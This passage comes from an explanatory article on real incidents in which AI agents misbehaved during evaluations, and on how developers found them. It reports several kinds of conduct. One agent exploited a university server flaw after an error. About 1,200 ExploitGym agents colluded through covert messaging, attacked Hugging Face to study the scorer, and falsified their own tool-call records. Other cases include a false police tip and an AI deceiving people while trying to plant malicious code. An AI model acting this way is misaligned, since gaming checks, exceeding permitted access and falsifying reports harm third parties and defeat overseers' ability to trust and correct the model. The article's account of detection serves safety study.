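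In two other cases, a model wrongly predicted what a click would do. In one, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

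Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculation. The agent responded to feedback from the environment, but it treated the error as an obstacle when it should have stopped and reported it.

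### Agents that studied their scorer

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to complete a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to attack a program through one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

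OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. After reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained each answer. Much of their joint work went into defeating the check they expected, and some agents falsified records of their own actions. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

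A run ended once the agent submitted its work, so an agent couldn't use the result to improve its next attempt. The group got around this by building what was in effect a feedback loop for learning about the score. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended, and some risked failing their own tasks to carry out experiments for the group.

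The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task. So, as with o3's reward hacking, ignorance of what people wanted doesn't explain the behaviour. The impossible tasks probably contributed, because an agent that can't pass legitimately has more reason to look for another way.

The investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI defined the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The falsified calls they found were small,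 obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed more careful falsifications.

### How the incidents came to light

Developers discovered some of these incidents long after they happened. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January case, which the company identified in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result is only partly reassuring, because most of the scanned runs probably gave the model neither an open connection nor a reason to attack anything. No one can calculate how often models attack real systems without knowing how many runs gave them the opportunity.

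Groups outside the AI developers found other cases. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Nightingale Collective discovered about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, which the agents had used to communicate during a web research task. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Liu and Gold, reporting for CNN, describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute ran the test itself, so it didn't depend on the developer to report the behaviour.

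Developers still control most of the evidence. Anthropic judged that the incidents in its October report had minimal real-world effects, but it kept most of the affected organisations confidential at their request, so outsiders can't easily check. Companies may have reasons to publish incidents and to hide them. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, warned in SC Media that AI companies that use such incidents for marketing are taking a serious legal risk. That risk could also discourage disclosure.

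The basic facts of the disclosed incidents are fairly reliable, because companies have little to gain from inventing break-ins at named or notified organisations. The explanations of the causes are less certain, and Anthropic revised its own between July and September. The incidents had no control group. Anthropic's reruns come closest to one, since they changed the evidence shown to the model and kept the rest of the history the same.

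### Consequences that produce no feedback

The agent's task ended when it submitted the false police tip through the form, and the tip went into records that neither the agent nor Anthropic could see. If the spam filter had let the tip through, a detective might have spent days investigating it without affecting the agent's observations or score.

Training can make this worse. Suppose a coding agent discovers a shortcut that raises its pass rate from 60% to 80% but overwrites another team's file in one run in 200. If the tests don't cover that file, every pass earns the full reward and training reinforces the shortcut. Running ten times as many attempts would measure the pass rate more accurately but still wouldn't reveal the damage. The developers also can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety, because the other team may not have noticed the missing data or may not know what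 caused it.

Developers can get more feedback on an agent's effects by checking the systems it touched and giving outsiders a way to report problems. This works only for effects that someone thinks to look for, and it comes too late for irreversible ones. Developers therefore also need safeguards that apply before the agent acts, such as cutting off its access, blocking certain actions or requiring a person's approval. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents more false tips from those tests, but it also removes real websites' responses, which the agents could have learned from.
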